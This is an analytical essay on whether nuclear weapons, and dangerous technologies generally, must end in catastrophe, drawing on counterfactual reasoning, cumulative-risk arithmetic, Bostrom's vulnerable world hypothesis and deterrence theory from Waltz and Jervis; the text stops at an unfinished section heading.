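# Whether a dangerous technology must end in catastrophe: what nuclear weapons show

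## The question and how it can be tested

Some people hold that a sufficiently destructive technology will eventually destroy the civilisation that has it. Others hold that the outcome depends on physical facts, engineering, political choices or luck. Nuclear weapons are the natural case for testing these views because rival states have lived with them for more than eighty years.

The United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki with atomic bombs in August 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years later. By 1950 many serious people, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, expected the century to end in either a ruinous nuclear war or a single world government. By October 2026 neither had happened. Nine states have nuclear weapons, no higher authority governs them, and nobody has exploded one in war since Nagasaki.

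The forecasters may have been wrong, or only early. Deciding which requires a more exact question than "are we doomed?" and a few defined terms.

### The weapons and who has them

A fission weapon gets its energy from splitting heavy atoms. When a neutron strikes the nucleus of certain forms of uranium or plutonium, the nucleus splits, releasing energy and two or three more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. If enough of the material is packed closely together, the reaction multiplies and releases its energy in about a millionth of a second. The Hiroshima bomb released as much energy as roughly 15,000 tonnes of TNT. A thermonuclear weapon, or hydrogen bomb, uses a fission explosion to compress and heat a second stage, in which forms of hydrogen fuse. The first full-scale American test, in 1952, yielded about 10 million tonnes, roughly 700 times as much as the Hiroshima bomb.

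Fissile material is enriched uranium or plutonium that can sustain the chain reaction of a nuclear explosion. Uranium straight from the ground cannot do this, and turning it into usable material requires large, expensive facilities. Anyone trying to stop or detect a weapons programme therefore looks first for fissile material.

The nine nuclear-armed states are the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. In *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook, Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate that these states had 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 were in military stockpiles for potential use, roughly 130 more than a year earlier. The rest were retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. In a parallel count for the Federation of American Scientists, Kristensen, Korda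 and colleagues (2026) give the same totals but count 3,912 warheads on missiles or at bomber bases, compared with 4,012 in the SIPRI chapter. Governments keep the real numbers secret, so a difference of a hundred is unsurprising, even between estimates that share authors. According to a Federation statement quoted in The Washington Times (2026), the United States and Russia have about 86 percent of all warheads.

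Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening retaliation. Proliferation is the spread of nuclear weapons to more states. Arms control covers agreed limits on the number, type, testing, spread or use of weapons. Verification is how one party checks that another keeps an agreement.

### Three claims that people run together

"The bomb was inevitable" can mean that somebody was bound to develop it, that it was bound to spread, or that it is bound to end in catastrophe. These are separate claims, and evidence for one can give almost no support to another.

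Nerve gas shows how development can go ahead without the predicted catastrophe. Between the wars, many Europeans expected gas dropped from aircraft to empty whole cities. German chemists discovered the nerve agent tabun in 1936, and within a few decades several states had large stocks of nerve agents. Germany held thousands of tonnes of tabun during the Second World War but did not use it on the battlefield. Iraq used nerve agents against Iran and its own Kurdish population in the 1980s, killing thousands. That was an atrocity, but the predicted gassing of Europe's cities never happened, and nearly every state has since joined a treaty banning chemical weapons.

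The hydrogen bomb shows that whether a weapon is developed and how widely it spreads are separate questions. Five states tested one between 1952 and 1968, each mindful of its rivals, which fits the idea that somebody was always going to build it. In the nearly six decades since, only a couple of other states have claimed to have tested one.

People usually argue that development is inevitable because if one state abstains, a rival will go ahead. That may well be right, but it concerns the incentive to have a weapon, not whether anyone will fire it or whether a war would stop early. Conversely, eighty years without nuclear war do not show that governments in the 1940s could have agreed not to build nuclear weapons.

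### Necessary relative to what?

An outcome is necessary here if, with certain facts held fixed, it follows under every realistic variation of the other conditions. It is contingent if some realistic change in physics, engineering, politics or chance would have prevented it or brought it about.

Most of the disagreement comes from which facts people hold fixed. If we fix only the physics of fission, nuclear war is plainly not necessary, since a world with one government would have no rival states to fight it. If we also fix the existence of rival states, war becomes possible, though flawless deterrence could still prevent it indefinitely. If we then add unlimited time and human error, so that officers sometimes misread radar screens and leaders sometimes misjudge each other, there is a serious case that catastrophe is inevitable. So a person who says that catastrophe is inevitable and a person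 who replies that international control would have prevented it may not disagree about anything, because only the first is treating the rivalry between states as fixed.

If we take every fact about the world on a particular morning as given, whatever happens that afternoon may look necessary. A claim that something must happen is therefore interesting only to the extent that it rests on a few general facts that would be hard to change.

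In 1938 nobody knew whether the laws of nature permitted a bomb, or how hard it would be to make one. This uncertainty is normal for a technology that still exists only on paper, so it is realistic to ask what happens if the physics turns out otherwise. That makes physics reasonable to vary, even though the laws themselves were never going to be different.

The most sweeping version of the necessity view is technological determinism, which holds that technology follows its own course and largely determines what society does with it. Scholars use the term mostly as an accusation, and it covers both strong and weak claims. In the strong form, technology is the only cause that matters. Once physicists understand fission, the bomb, its spread and its use all follow, and governments affect only when these things happen. In the weak form, a technology has a momentum that no single government controls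 and pushes societies in particular directions, but other causes can counteract it.

The weak form is hard to deny, and it allows for individual decisions to be open even when the overall pattern can look fixed. A cabinet can turn a weapon down in a particular year, but over a century of military competition, states that turn weapons down may lose ground to states that adopt them. The strong form is easier to assume without noticing than to defend. *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war* (2019) warns that military historians can fall into determinist analysis without ever stating it as a thesis.

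### The test

A claim that some technology must end in catastrophe can go through four steps.

1. State the catastrophe precisely. One bomb on one city, a war that kills a hundred million people, the collapse of industrial civilisation and human extinction are different outcomes, and an argument for the mildest does little for the worst. The statement needs a period too, or at least a rate. "Eventually" is compatible with any amount of peace.
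2. List the conditions on the path to it.
3. Change one condition at a time, within realistic limits.
4. See whether the catastrophe still happens, by the original route or by another one.

A civilisation-ending nuclear war would require roughly the following. A weapon of that power is physically possible. At least two hostile states acquire the fissile material and build warheads in large numbers. A crisis, an accident or a false alarm gives someone a reason to fire. The people with authority give the order, and the people below them carry it out. The other side retaliates, and the exchange continues past the first few detonations. Finally, the damage is too great for the survivors to recover from.

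If a realistic change to any one of these conditions would prevent the catastrophe permanently, the catastrophe depends on that condition. Anyone who argues that the catastrophe is inevitable has to show either that no such change was available or that changing one condition only delays it.

### What counts as a fair variation

The third step relies on counterfactuals, statements about what would have happened if something had been different. Many historians regard these as idle speculation. Fearon (1991), in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*, replied that anyone who makes causal claims about single events must use them, whether openly or by accident. Saying that something caused a particular war implies that without it the war would not have happened, or would have been less likely.

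The best-known rules for doing it openly come from Tetlock and Belkin (2020), in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics*, a volume that first appeared in 1996. They propose six:

- say exactly what changes and what it is supposed to affect;
- use linking principles that are compatible with one another and with the change;
- rewrite as little well-established history as possible;
- keep the linking principles consistent with well-established theory;
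- keep them consistent with well-established statistical regularities;
- check whether the same principles have testable implications elsewhere, and whether those hold up.

The second rule, which philosophers call cotenability, undermines the most arguments in practice. Fearon illustrates it with the First World War. Stephen Van Evera, a political scientist, argued that Europe's generals and statesmen believed whoever struck first would have a great advantage, and that without this "cult of the offensive" the crisis of July 1914 would probably have stayed a minor Balkan quarrel. Scott Sagan objected that removing the belief would have changed other things too. Powers with purely defensive doctrines could not have made credible threats on behalf of their allies, and that might have brought on wars of a different kind. On Fearon's account this is the right sort of objection, because a critic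 must show what else would have changed and how that would have altered the result, not just claim that the original change could never have happened.

Even a small change to history can remove the event it was meant to alter. Lebow (2000), in *What's So Different About a Counterfactual?*, supposes that Richard Nixon had won the 1960 presidential election, which he lost very narrowly. In the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, Nixon might well have ordered an air strike instead of the blockade John F. Kennedy chose. But a president that hawkish would probably also have sent American forces to rescue the failing Bay of Pigs invasion in April 1961. With Fidel Castro overthrown, Cuba would not have been communist, and the Soviet Union would not have put missiles there.

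Lebow distinguishes plausible changes to history from "miracle" ones. A world in which Archduke Franz Ferdinand survives his 1914 visit to Sarajevo is entirely plausible, because the assassin was close enough to shoot him only after the motorcade took a wrong turn. A postwar world without nuclear weapons is a miracle change, because a century of science and politics would have to be different, although the first bomb could easily have come earlier or later.

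Miracles are still useful for testing causes. To find out whether nuclear weapons *caused* the long peace among the great powers, we have to imagine their absence, however far-fetched. Fearon insists that whether a cause had to occur has no direct bearing on whether it was a cause. But a miracle can't show that an outcome was *contingent*, because contingency is defined by what realistic changes could have altered. *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals* (Virmajoki 2020) makes much the same distinction. It argues that explanations don't always have to follow the rule of minimal rewriting, but that the rule is needed to show contingency. Many arguments about whether the bomb "had to" lead anywhere in particular use miracles to answer the question about contingency.

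The more uncertain steps a scenario has, the less likely it is to come true in full. With five steps, each as likely as not, the chance is about 3 percent, and with eight it is below half a percent. This is a reason to doubt detailed stories of how the world might have been saved or how it might have ended, but it does not mean that what actually happened was inevitable. As Lebow points out, the future can remain open even when each of many alternative worlds is improbable. Likewise, the chance of nuclear war by some route may be high even if each particular route is unlikely.

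The other hazard is that a changed history can still lead to the same outcome. Lebow cites two historians who think the Spanish Armada could have landed an army in 1588 and conquered England, but that Spain's overstretched empire would have lost the country again fairly soon. People who argue that nuclear war is inevitable usually reason in a similar way, that if one crisis is avoided, there will be another. So it is not enough to show that a single decision averted a single war, and the analyst also has to follow the altered history forward for some time. But claiming that later events would have restored the original outcome is also a convenient way to dismiss a counterfactual. In a survey that Lebow describes, the international relations specialists most attached to general theories were the most dismissive of plausible alternatives, and the most likely to invoke later events that would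 return history to its original course.

Theory cannot yet settle such disputes. Tetlock and Belkin found it disturbing that each school of thought can supply its own favourite counterfactuals. Virmajoki finds this tolerable and would map the possible histories that each theory allows. Lebow doubts that international relations has any generally accepted theory for counterfactuals to be consistent with. Anyone who says "deterrence would have held anyway" or "someone would have fired eventually" should therefore name the principle behind the claim, so that others can challenge it.

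Experts' instincts are not much of a guide either. Lebow reports that he and Tetlock asked foreign policy experts when a peaceful end to the missile crisis became inevitable, and also when every more violent ending became impossible. These are logically the same question, but the experts saw substantially more room for a different outcome when they answered the second version. In another experiment, one group judged the crisis without any prompting, a second first saw three junctures at which it might have turned, and a third saw the junctures together with arguments for why each was plausible. The more people were prompted to consider alternatives, the less inevitable the outcome seemed. Lebow treats this as a remedy for hindsight bias, which makes the past look more settled than it was, but he also says that it works by exploiting a second bias, the tendency to find vivid scenarios likely.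 The experiments therefore show that judgements of inevitability are easily changed, but not how inevitable the outcome should be judged to be.

### Why one surviving world proves neither view

Fearon describes the basic difficulty in terms of a study's degrees of freedom, which are the number of cases minus the number of explanatory variables minus one. With one case and one proposed cause, the result is minus one, which cannot support a causal claim. His example is the absence of war among the major powers since 1945, for which he lists four candidate explanations: the division of the world between two dominant powers, nuclear weapons, successful balancing among states, and a growing distaste for major war in rich societies. One case and four causes give minus four degrees of freedom. Older history cannot supply the missing cases, because nuclear weapons did not exist before 1945.

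Survival so far does not show that deterrence or treaties work, or that the danger was ever small. It does not refute the pessimist either. If the chance of a nuclear war by now had been one in three, about two thirds of worlds like ours would have avoided one, and if it had been two in three, about a third still would have. A war in 1962 would have been just as ambiguous, because survivors with only one history to examine could not have told whether it was inevitable or an accident.

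Lebow describes the technique of breaking a single history into a series of similar episodes and comparing them, which allows the nuclear age to be studied as more than one case. The nuclear record contains many such episodes: governments decided whether to build a bomb, signed treaties or let them lapse, and went through crises and false alarms that ended in different ways. Within each type of episode, outcomes vary somewhat while background conditions stay fairly constant, so researchers can try to explain the differences. The method's weakness is that the episodes are not independent. Leaders remember the last crisis when they handle the next one, and governments considering a bomb look at what happened to others that tried to build one. Twenty episodes may therefore carry a good deal less information than twenty independent ones would.

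## The case that catastrophe is nearly certain over time

People who think catastrophe is nearly certain argue that a small risk, run every year without end, amounts to a certainty. Their argument allows for most years to pass safely and doesn't depend on any particular crisis ending badly. Several prominent people made forecasts on roughly this basis between 1945 and 1960, and some gave dates, so we can check whether they were right.

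### Russell, the atomic scientists and Snow

Russell was still writing *The Atomic Bomb* (1945) when he heard about Nagasaki. In it he declared that "either war or civilization must end". He expected the next war to wipe out every large city on both sides and leave small farming communities living as in the Dark Ages. He proposed an international authority that controlled all uranium and had the sole power to make bombs, but feared this was Utopian, because neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would pool its weapons.

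In his 1950 essay "The Future of Mankind", Bertrand Russell predicted that, unless something quite unforeseeable occurred, one of three things would happen before the end of the century: the end of human life and perhaps of all life on the planet, a reversion to barbarism after a catastrophic fall in population, or the unification of the world under a single government with a monopoly of all the major weapons of war. The Japan Times (2016) recounts that he saw world government as the only alternative to extinction or barbarism. None of the three had happened by the end of the century.

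Russell understood the technology well. Lackey (1984), in *Russell's contribution to the study of nuclear weapons policy*, reports that he told the House of Lords in November 1945 that atomic weapons would soon become cheaper and more destructive, that a hydrogen bomb would follow, and that the Soviet Union would have its own atomic bomb within a few years. All of this came true, whereas General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, did not expect a Soviet bomb before 1965. Russell was wrong about what governments would do once they had the weapons. UnHerd (2021) suggested ten unforeseeable things that might explain why his forecast failed, including mutual deterrence, the trouble of building an arsenal, and luck. If the reason was deterrence, the danger may have been much smaller than Russell thought, but if it was luck, he may have judged the danger correctly.

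Scientists who had worked on the bomb put the same choice into a slogan, "one world or none", which was also the title of a book of essays they published in 1946. They argued that there was no scientific secret to keep, that other countries could build a bomb within a few years, and that no adequate defence was likely. These claims have held up well. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, and no country today could stop a large missile attack. The slogan gave no deadline, so strictly speaking nothing has refuted it. But its supporters hardly expected the world to go eighty years without either uniting or being destroyed, and their political conclusion did not follow from their technical claims.

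C. P. Snow, a British novelist who had trained as a scientist and spent twenty years as an official, was bolder about dates in his 1960 address *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*. He said governments could accept some risk by limiting nuclear weapons, starting with an end to testing. Or they could fail to agree, in which case the arms race would accelerate, China and several other states would have a stock of bombs within six years, and some of those bombs would be going off within ten. He called this second course "a certainty of disaster".

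China tested a bomb in 1964, but the "several other states" in Snow's forecast had not followed by 1966, and by the end of 1970 no nuclear weapon had exploded in war or by accident. His forecast was conditional, and in 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing everywhere except underground. This only partly excuses the forecast. Underground tests and the arms race continued, so much of the condition he attached to the disaster was met.

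Snow reasoned from two things he said scientists knew. One was an "engineering truth", that a dozen or more states could equip themselves with the bomb in about six years. The other was a "statistical truth", that if enough states made enough of these weapons, some would blow up through accident, folly or madness. The engineering claim was about what states *could* do, but Snow treated it as a forecast of what they would do. The statistical claim is the cumulative-risk argument without numbers, and it can't give a date unless someone estimates the risk.

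### How a small annual risk adds up

The hazard rate is the probability that the catastrophe happens in a given year if it has not happened yet. Suppose it is 1% every year. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is then 0.99 for one year, 0.99 × 0.99 for two years, and 0.99^81, or about 44%, for the 81 years from 1945 to 2026. For 300 years it is about 5%. At this rate, a world that has avoided catastrophe so far has about even odds of avoiding it for another 69 years.

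The same arithmetic shows how extreme Snow's forecast was. With a 1% annual hazard, the chance of an explosion within ten years is just under 10%. Snow could have been 95% sure of one only if the hazard were about 26% a year.

This all assumes that the hazard stays the same. Suppose instead that it starts at 1% and falls by a tenth each year, to 0.9%, then 0.81%, and so on. After 22 years it is about a tenth of what it was. The yearly risks add up to only 10% over all future years, and the chance that the catastrophe never happens is about 90%.

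| Hazard per year | Chance of surviving 81 years | 300 years | 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, constant | 44% | 5% | 0.004% |
| 0.1%, constant | 92% | 74% | 37% |
| 0.01%, constant | 99% | 97% | 90% |
| 1% at first, falling by a tenth each year | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Catastrophe is certain in the long run only if the sum of the yearly hazards over all future years grows without limit. A hazard that falls for a while and then stays at some floor, however low, meets this condition, and so does one that keeps falling but too slowly. If the hazard is 1% in the first year, half of that in the second, a third of it in the third, and so on, the sum has no limit and catastrophe is eventually certain. Yet the chance of getting through the first million years is about 87%, so eventual certainty can have no practical importance.

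So besides the arithmetic, the strong form of the argument assumes that the hazard is high enough to matter within centuries, and that something keeps it from falling so fast that catastrophe may never happen.

### Why the hazard might not fall

In a 1959 book, Russell compared the Cold War to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve earns contempt. The players may get away with it a few times, he wrote, but sooner or later neither side will be able to face the humiliation of swerving, and both will plunge the world into destruction. On this account, each crisis is another round of the game, and surviving one does not make the next safer.

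Lackey considers the analogy a real contribution to strategy and could find no earlier use of it. He also thinks Russell missed a major change. The first nuclear-powered submarines designed to carry ballistic missiles were under construction that year, and by the late 1960s both superpowers had a second-strike capability, meaning forces that could retaliate after a surprise attack. That removed much of the advantage of striking first. Lackey expects that Russell would have replied that the new system, though far more stable, must still eventually lead to war. In the table, that reply corresponds to a row below the top one, with the hazard still constant.

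The political scientist Matthew Rendall (2022) gives a fuller argument in *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise*. He begins by claiming that anything with some chance of happening in a limited time will almost certainly happen if we wait long enough. That goes too far, since the falling hazard in the table never reaches zero and yet the catastrophe probably never happens. But Rendall also says "barring major change", and most of his paper explains why major change does not come. That explanation supports his conclusion more than the statistics do.

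He borrows the term "predictable surprise" for a disaster that decision-makers had all the information they needed to foresee but still failed to prepare for, as with COVID-19. Part of his explanation is psychological. People judge a danger by how easily they can picture it, and most people are now too young to remember Hiroshima. They also take a long run without an accident as evidence of safety. Before the Challenger disaster, NASA officials grew more relaxed about small design flaws with each successful shuttle flight.

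The other part is self-interest. Rendall calls nuclear deterrence a "front-loaded good" because the people alive now get the benefits, which are status and what many believe is a lower risk of conventional war, while later generations will probably suffer most of the harm. Each generation may therefore gain, on average, by leaving the problem to the next one, until a war happens. If the chance of war is 1% a year, a leader who ignores the problem for a four-year term has a 96% chance of finishing the term without one.

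The opinion surveys he cites are decent evidence that the public postpones the problem of nuclear war. In two online surveys in 2018, Americans put their chance of being affected by a nuclear attack in their lifetimes at close to 50%. Yet in mid-2022, a few months after Russia invaded Ukraine, Americans named inflation as the country's most serious problem by a sizable margin. When researchers in the 1980s asked Americans why they had not chosen nuclear war as the most important danger, the most common answer was that it was a worry for the distant future. The surveys are weaker evidence that governments postpone the problem too, because governments can reduce a risk without voters paying attention.

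Rendall estimates the annual risk only loosely, as closer to one in a hundred than to one in a million. If "closer" is measured in orders of magnitude, any risk above one in 10,000 fits, and at one in 10,000 the world has a 97% chance of getting through the next 300 years. He acknowledges the point about time scales by quoting Joseph Nye, another political scientist, who remarked that over eight thousand years humankind may have other concerns and will probably have colonies in space. Rendall replies that the Cold War record does not suggest we have nearly that long.

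The argument also depends on whether the annual risk is of any nuclear war or only of one that would end civilisation. Rendall accepts that the next use of nuclear weapons may be small and purely military, but finds it implausible that states could keep every nuclear conflict limited for the rest of history. That seems right given unlimited time, but if some nuclear wars stay limited, catastrophe takes longer to become nearly certain. If one nuclear war in ten would end civilisation, a 1% annual risk of nuclear war is a 0.1% annual risk of the end of civilisation, which gives civilisation a 74% chance of surviving 300 years.

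His comparison with flying supports his argument, but it also shows that a hazard can fall. He says we credit a safe landing to the pilot's skill and the aeroplane's design, but planes do sometimes crash, so airlines cannot expect their luck to hold forever. That is true, but flying is far safer per trip than it was in the 1960s, largely because investigators have learned from crashes. Worryingly, nuclear-armed states have had no nuclear war to learn from, and might not be able to learn much from the first.

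Rendall thinks disarmament would be feasible under an international government with the power to enforce it, but states value their sovereignty more than disarmament. So even on his account, catastrophe follows only if politics stays roughly as it is.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom made that political condition part of the claim and extended the argument from nuclear weapons to technology in general.

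Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that invariably or by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity can't put a ball back once it is drawn, and Bostrom thinks we have avoided a black one by luck rather than careful policy. He counts nuclear weapons as grey because a bomb requires several kilograms of fissile material, which is hard to produce.

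The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation sufficiently leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. That condition has three features:

- States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even in ways that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes.
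- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly when vital national security interests are at stake.
- People and states have widely varying motives. Many pursue money, power or status, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

"Devastation" means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today, or a fall of more than half in world economic output lasting over a decade. Bostrom sets the threshold below extinction because he wants to know when the semi-anarchic default condition becomes bad enough to justify drastic political change, and a disaster far short of extinction could justify it. "By default" means for as long as that condition lasts.

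He distinguishes four types of vulnerability:

- Type-1: mass destruction becomes easy for individuals or small groups. The example is "easy nukes", a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery.
- Type-2a: a few powerful actors can devastate civilisation and have incentives to do it. In "safe first strike", a nuclear power that attacks first can destroy its rival's forces and escape retaliation.
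- Type-2b: a great many actors each have an incentive to do a little damage, and the total is devastating. In "worse global warming", the climate is several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide, and ordinary emissions lead to 15 or 20 degrees of warming instead of about three.
- Type-0: a technology carries a hidden risk, and even well-coordinated people go ahead because they wrongly believe the benefits outweigh the costs. In "surprising strangelets", a physics experiment sets off a process that converts the whole planet into an exotic form of matter.

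Type-1 involves a trade-off between ease and destructiveness. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a pathogen that killed billions from a single release, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably be gone within a few years, because only one team would have to succeed.

Physicists give the strangelet scenario a negligible chance, but Bostrom worries that the analysis itself could be wrong, and he has a real example of such an error. Before the American Castle Bravo test of 1954, scientists calculated a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. They assumed that only one of the two main forms of lithium in the bomb would contribute to the reaction. Both did, and the yield was 15 megatons. In 1942, scientists on the bomb project had correctly calculated that a nuclear explosion would not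 ignite the atmosphere. Bostrom suggests we were lucky that the mistake was in the yield calculation and not in the earlier one.

### What the hypothesis does and does not claim

Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing while the three features stay fixed, devastation is almost certain. Enough political change could prevent it, so he is explicit that the hypothesis does not imply that civilisation is doomed. He regards whether the hypothesis is true as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

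He considers four ways out. Halting technological development is hardly realistic and would itself be a catastrophe. Changing people's motives would help little against Type-1 dangers, because some technologies would need only one malicious user. He guesses that halving the apocalyptic residual might cut the risk by 5 or 10%. The remaining options are much stronger preventive policing and much stronger global governance, and some vulnerabilities would need both. Even perfect domestic policing would not stop a government from launching a first strike, and a global body that could restrain governments would still need states that could watch a lone murderer in a basement.

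The urn argument has the same gap as the constant-hazard argument, with inventions in place of years. Drawing forever leads to a black ball if the chance on each draw stays above some fixed level, but the chance might fall if protective inventions accumulate. Bostrom accepts that a new defence can close a vulnerability, and he recommends slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones. He doubts that this would be enough for a technology that permanently favours destruction over defence, and nobody knows whether such a technology exists.

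The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, replied to the paper before its journal publication. Many people in technology were then claiming that small groups could do more and more damage with guns, germs, planes and computers, but Hanson had not yet seen a data series showing such a trend for any of these harms. He later added a remark by the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had plotted an index of weapon lethality over time. The index rose extremely steeply up to the hydrogen bomb, but an AK-47 and a nuclear weapon were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors could do.

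This is a good objection to the claim that we are visibly sliding towards a Type-1 world. It is weaker against Bostrom, whose hypothesis requires only one discovery, not a trend, and it does not apply to states. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen recalls that Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and knew naval weapons well, said "as an expert in explosives" that the atomic bomb would never go off. Leahy could not have learned otherwise from the history of conventional explosives.

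Hanson also thinks Bostrom looked for new benefits of strong governance without looking equally hard for new dangers. Lawyers say that bad cases make bad law, and Hanson worries that extreme, unlikely scenarios make bad policy in the same way. For every such scenario that supports more government, there may be another that supports less, and weighing them against each other is very hard.

Nielsen is more sympathetic. He proposes a rough opposite, the Friendly World Hypothesis, according to which it is extremely unlikely that any technology will make the end of civilisation near-inevitable, even under semi-anarchic conditions. He sees a continuum of positions between the two, and complains that many technology enthusiasts assume the friendly end without arguing for it. He held that view for most of his life, but now doubts that open, aggressive basic research should continue forever.

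He also explains why the dispute is hard to settle. The hypothesis covers all possible future technologies, far more than anyone could explore. If someone invented a cheap way to wipe us out, that would refute the friendly view but would not show that the outcome had been near-inevitable. A technology's destructive power also depends on more than physics. A pathogen's danger depends on people's immune defences, and fire is much less dangerous in a city with fire-resistant materials, firefighters and building laws. So whether a ball is black depends partly on which balls have already been drawn from the urn. The hypothesis is therefore more a matter of plausibility than of testing, and surviving nuclear weapons is weak evidence either way.

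### The dangers of the cure

Even if the argument is right and only much stronger policing or a world authority would remove the danger, those remedies might be catastrophic too. For example, between 1945 and 1948 Russell repeatedly urged the West to threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control. As Lackey reconstructs his reasoning, a two-sided nuclear war was likely once both sides had the bomb, so a smaller, one-sided war before then would be the lesser evil. But the United States had no more than fifty bombs in 1948, and in a mock raid on Dayton, Ohio, that year, not one of its bombers completed its mission as planned. Lackey concludes that a preventive war could only have meant a massacre in Russia followed by a Soviet occupation of Western Europe. The war it was meant to prevent has not happened in the 78 years since.

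Bostrom describes an extreme form his remedy might take, the "High-tech Panopticon." Everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, software checks the feed for suspicious activity, and officers review what it flags. He estimates that monitoring the whole world this way would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world economic output. He concedes that such a system could protect despots from rebellion and let a majority impose its intolerance on everyone else, and that a world government captured by a bad enough ideology might end political progress permanently.

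The cumulative-risk argument applies to these dangers as well. If a world government had a 1% chance each year of falling permanently under a tyrant, it would have only a 5% chance of avoiding that for 300 years. The objection that deterrence has to work forever therefore also applies to the institution that replaces it.

Bostrom replies that he has given only one reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, that its weight depends on how likely the hypothesis is to be true, and that he has reached no overall verdict. But he argues against waiting until a black ball appears, because a surveillance system would take many years to build and there might be only days of warning. States could build the capacity early and leave most of it unused, with several independent bodies having to consent before anyone switched it on. A careful project begun in calm times might even lower the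 risk of tyranny by forestalling a cruder one begun in a panic. If it raised that risk somewhat, the protection might still be worth it. Nielsen hopes for a better system, with very strong guarantees that it would protect liberty as well as prevent catastrophe, but he does not yet have a design.

This is a reasonable reply to the charge that Bostrom ignored the downsides. It does not settle whether the remedy is safer than the danger it is meant to prevent, since he puts no probability on either. His evidence that governments will not act in time is the Cold War, when both superpowers feared annihilation for decades yet achieved only limited disarmament. But neither was annihilated, so anyone who uses the Cold War to show that states cannot solve the problem also has to explain why their failure has not yet led to catastrophe.

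## The case that nuclear weapons prevent their own use

One explanation for the absence of nuclear war since 1945 is that the bomb itself prevented it. On this view, nuclear weapons are so destructive that nuclear-armed governments dare not fight each other, however much they dislike each other and whatever treaties they sign. The technology still decides the outcome, as it does in the most pessimistic forecasts, but here it leads governments to show restraint.

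The political scientist Kenneth Waltz took this argument furthest in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: More May Be Better* (1981). He argued that a slow spread of the bomb to more states would probably make war less likely.

### Why fear of retaliation makes leaders cautious

In Waltz's account, a government with conventional weapons usually goes to war after asking whether it would win, and it can easily get the answer wrong. Britain and France blundered into the Crimean War in the 1850s with vague plans, expecting an easy victory. In 1914 Germany and France both hoped to win, although each thought the two sides were about equal. Even a government that thought it might lose could assume that its country would survive.

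Nuclear war threatens a country's survival, and anyone can see that danger without a precise estimate of the military balance. A state can lose roughly as many cities as its enemy can deliver warheads, and the prospect of losing two rather than ten will hardly tempt anyone to attack. So the misjudgements that start conventional wars become much harder to make.

Once deterrence has failed, retaliating gains the victim nothing and may bring down more warheads, so an aggressor might gamble that the victim would hold back. Waltz replies that the aggressor would be staking its own existence on that guess. Retaliation doesn't have to be certain, because a modest chance of losing everything is enough to deter. He therefore thinks a country with a small arsenal can deter one with a large arsenal. In 1981, for example, more than a quarter of Egyptians lived in four cities, and he doubts that any government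 would risk losses on that scale.

Waltz applies this argument to reckless rulers too. Idi Amin of Uganda stopped goading Britain as soon as it seemed Britain might really send troops, and Muammar Gaddafi of Libya kept his 1977 border fighting with Egypt limited. On Waltz's account, neither man had to be especially rational, only unwilling to run catastrophic risks. He argues that even Hitler calculated realistically between 1936 and 1939, and that the prospect of immediate mass destruction in Germany would almost surely have stopped him.

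Hitler in 1945 is a harder case. Waltz admits it is easy to believe that Hitler would have fired nuclear weapons as the Allied armies closed in, whatever happened to Germany. He answers that a ruler facing certain defeat may lose his authority (Hitler apparently ordered gas warfare early that year and nobody complied), and that no enemy would push a nuclear state to total defeat. The second answer is stronger, because one ignored order is weak evidence and missile crews trained to launch within minutes have less time to reconsider.

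### The nuclear revolution

Robert Jervis argued in *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons* (1988) that an all-out nuclear war would differ from other wars because the destruction would be enormous, neither side would escape it, and it could all happen within days or even hours. He was answering another political scientist, John Mueller, who thought the bomb essentially irrelevant to the long peace. Mueller argued that the memory of the Second World War would have been enough to keep the peace. He compared conventional and nuclear war to jumping from a fifth floor and a fiftieth, because anyone who likes being alive will avoid both.

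Jervis replied that most people in the defeated countries survived that war and many went on to prosper, while the Soviet Union may well have thought victory worth its losses. In a conventional war, one side can hope to gain from fighting, and to win quickly, as Germany did in 1940, or negotiate before its losses become unbearable. It cannot count on any of these when any fighting might escalate to total destruction within hours.

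Jervis's 1989 book, *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution*, turned this argument into a general theory. When both sides have a second-strike capability, even the loser of a war can destroy the winner's society, so military victory and a larger arsenal both become pointless. He said that if nuclear weapons had the influence they ought to have, the superpowers would stay at peace, crises would be rare, and political outcomes would not depend closely on who had more weapons.

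This argument rests on physical facts and incentives and doesn't require rival sovereign states to unite, so it challenges the claim that the world had to unite or perish. But it does not imply that peace is certain. Jervis allowed that war could still come through inadvertence, loss of control or irrationality, and Waltz wrote that nuclear use, although unlikely, is always possible. Waltz also gave part of the credit for peace to the division of the world between two dominant powers, which is a fact about politics. Both defend the view that the hazard rate is low, but the cumulative-risk argument still applies to a low rate.

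### What the technology has to provide

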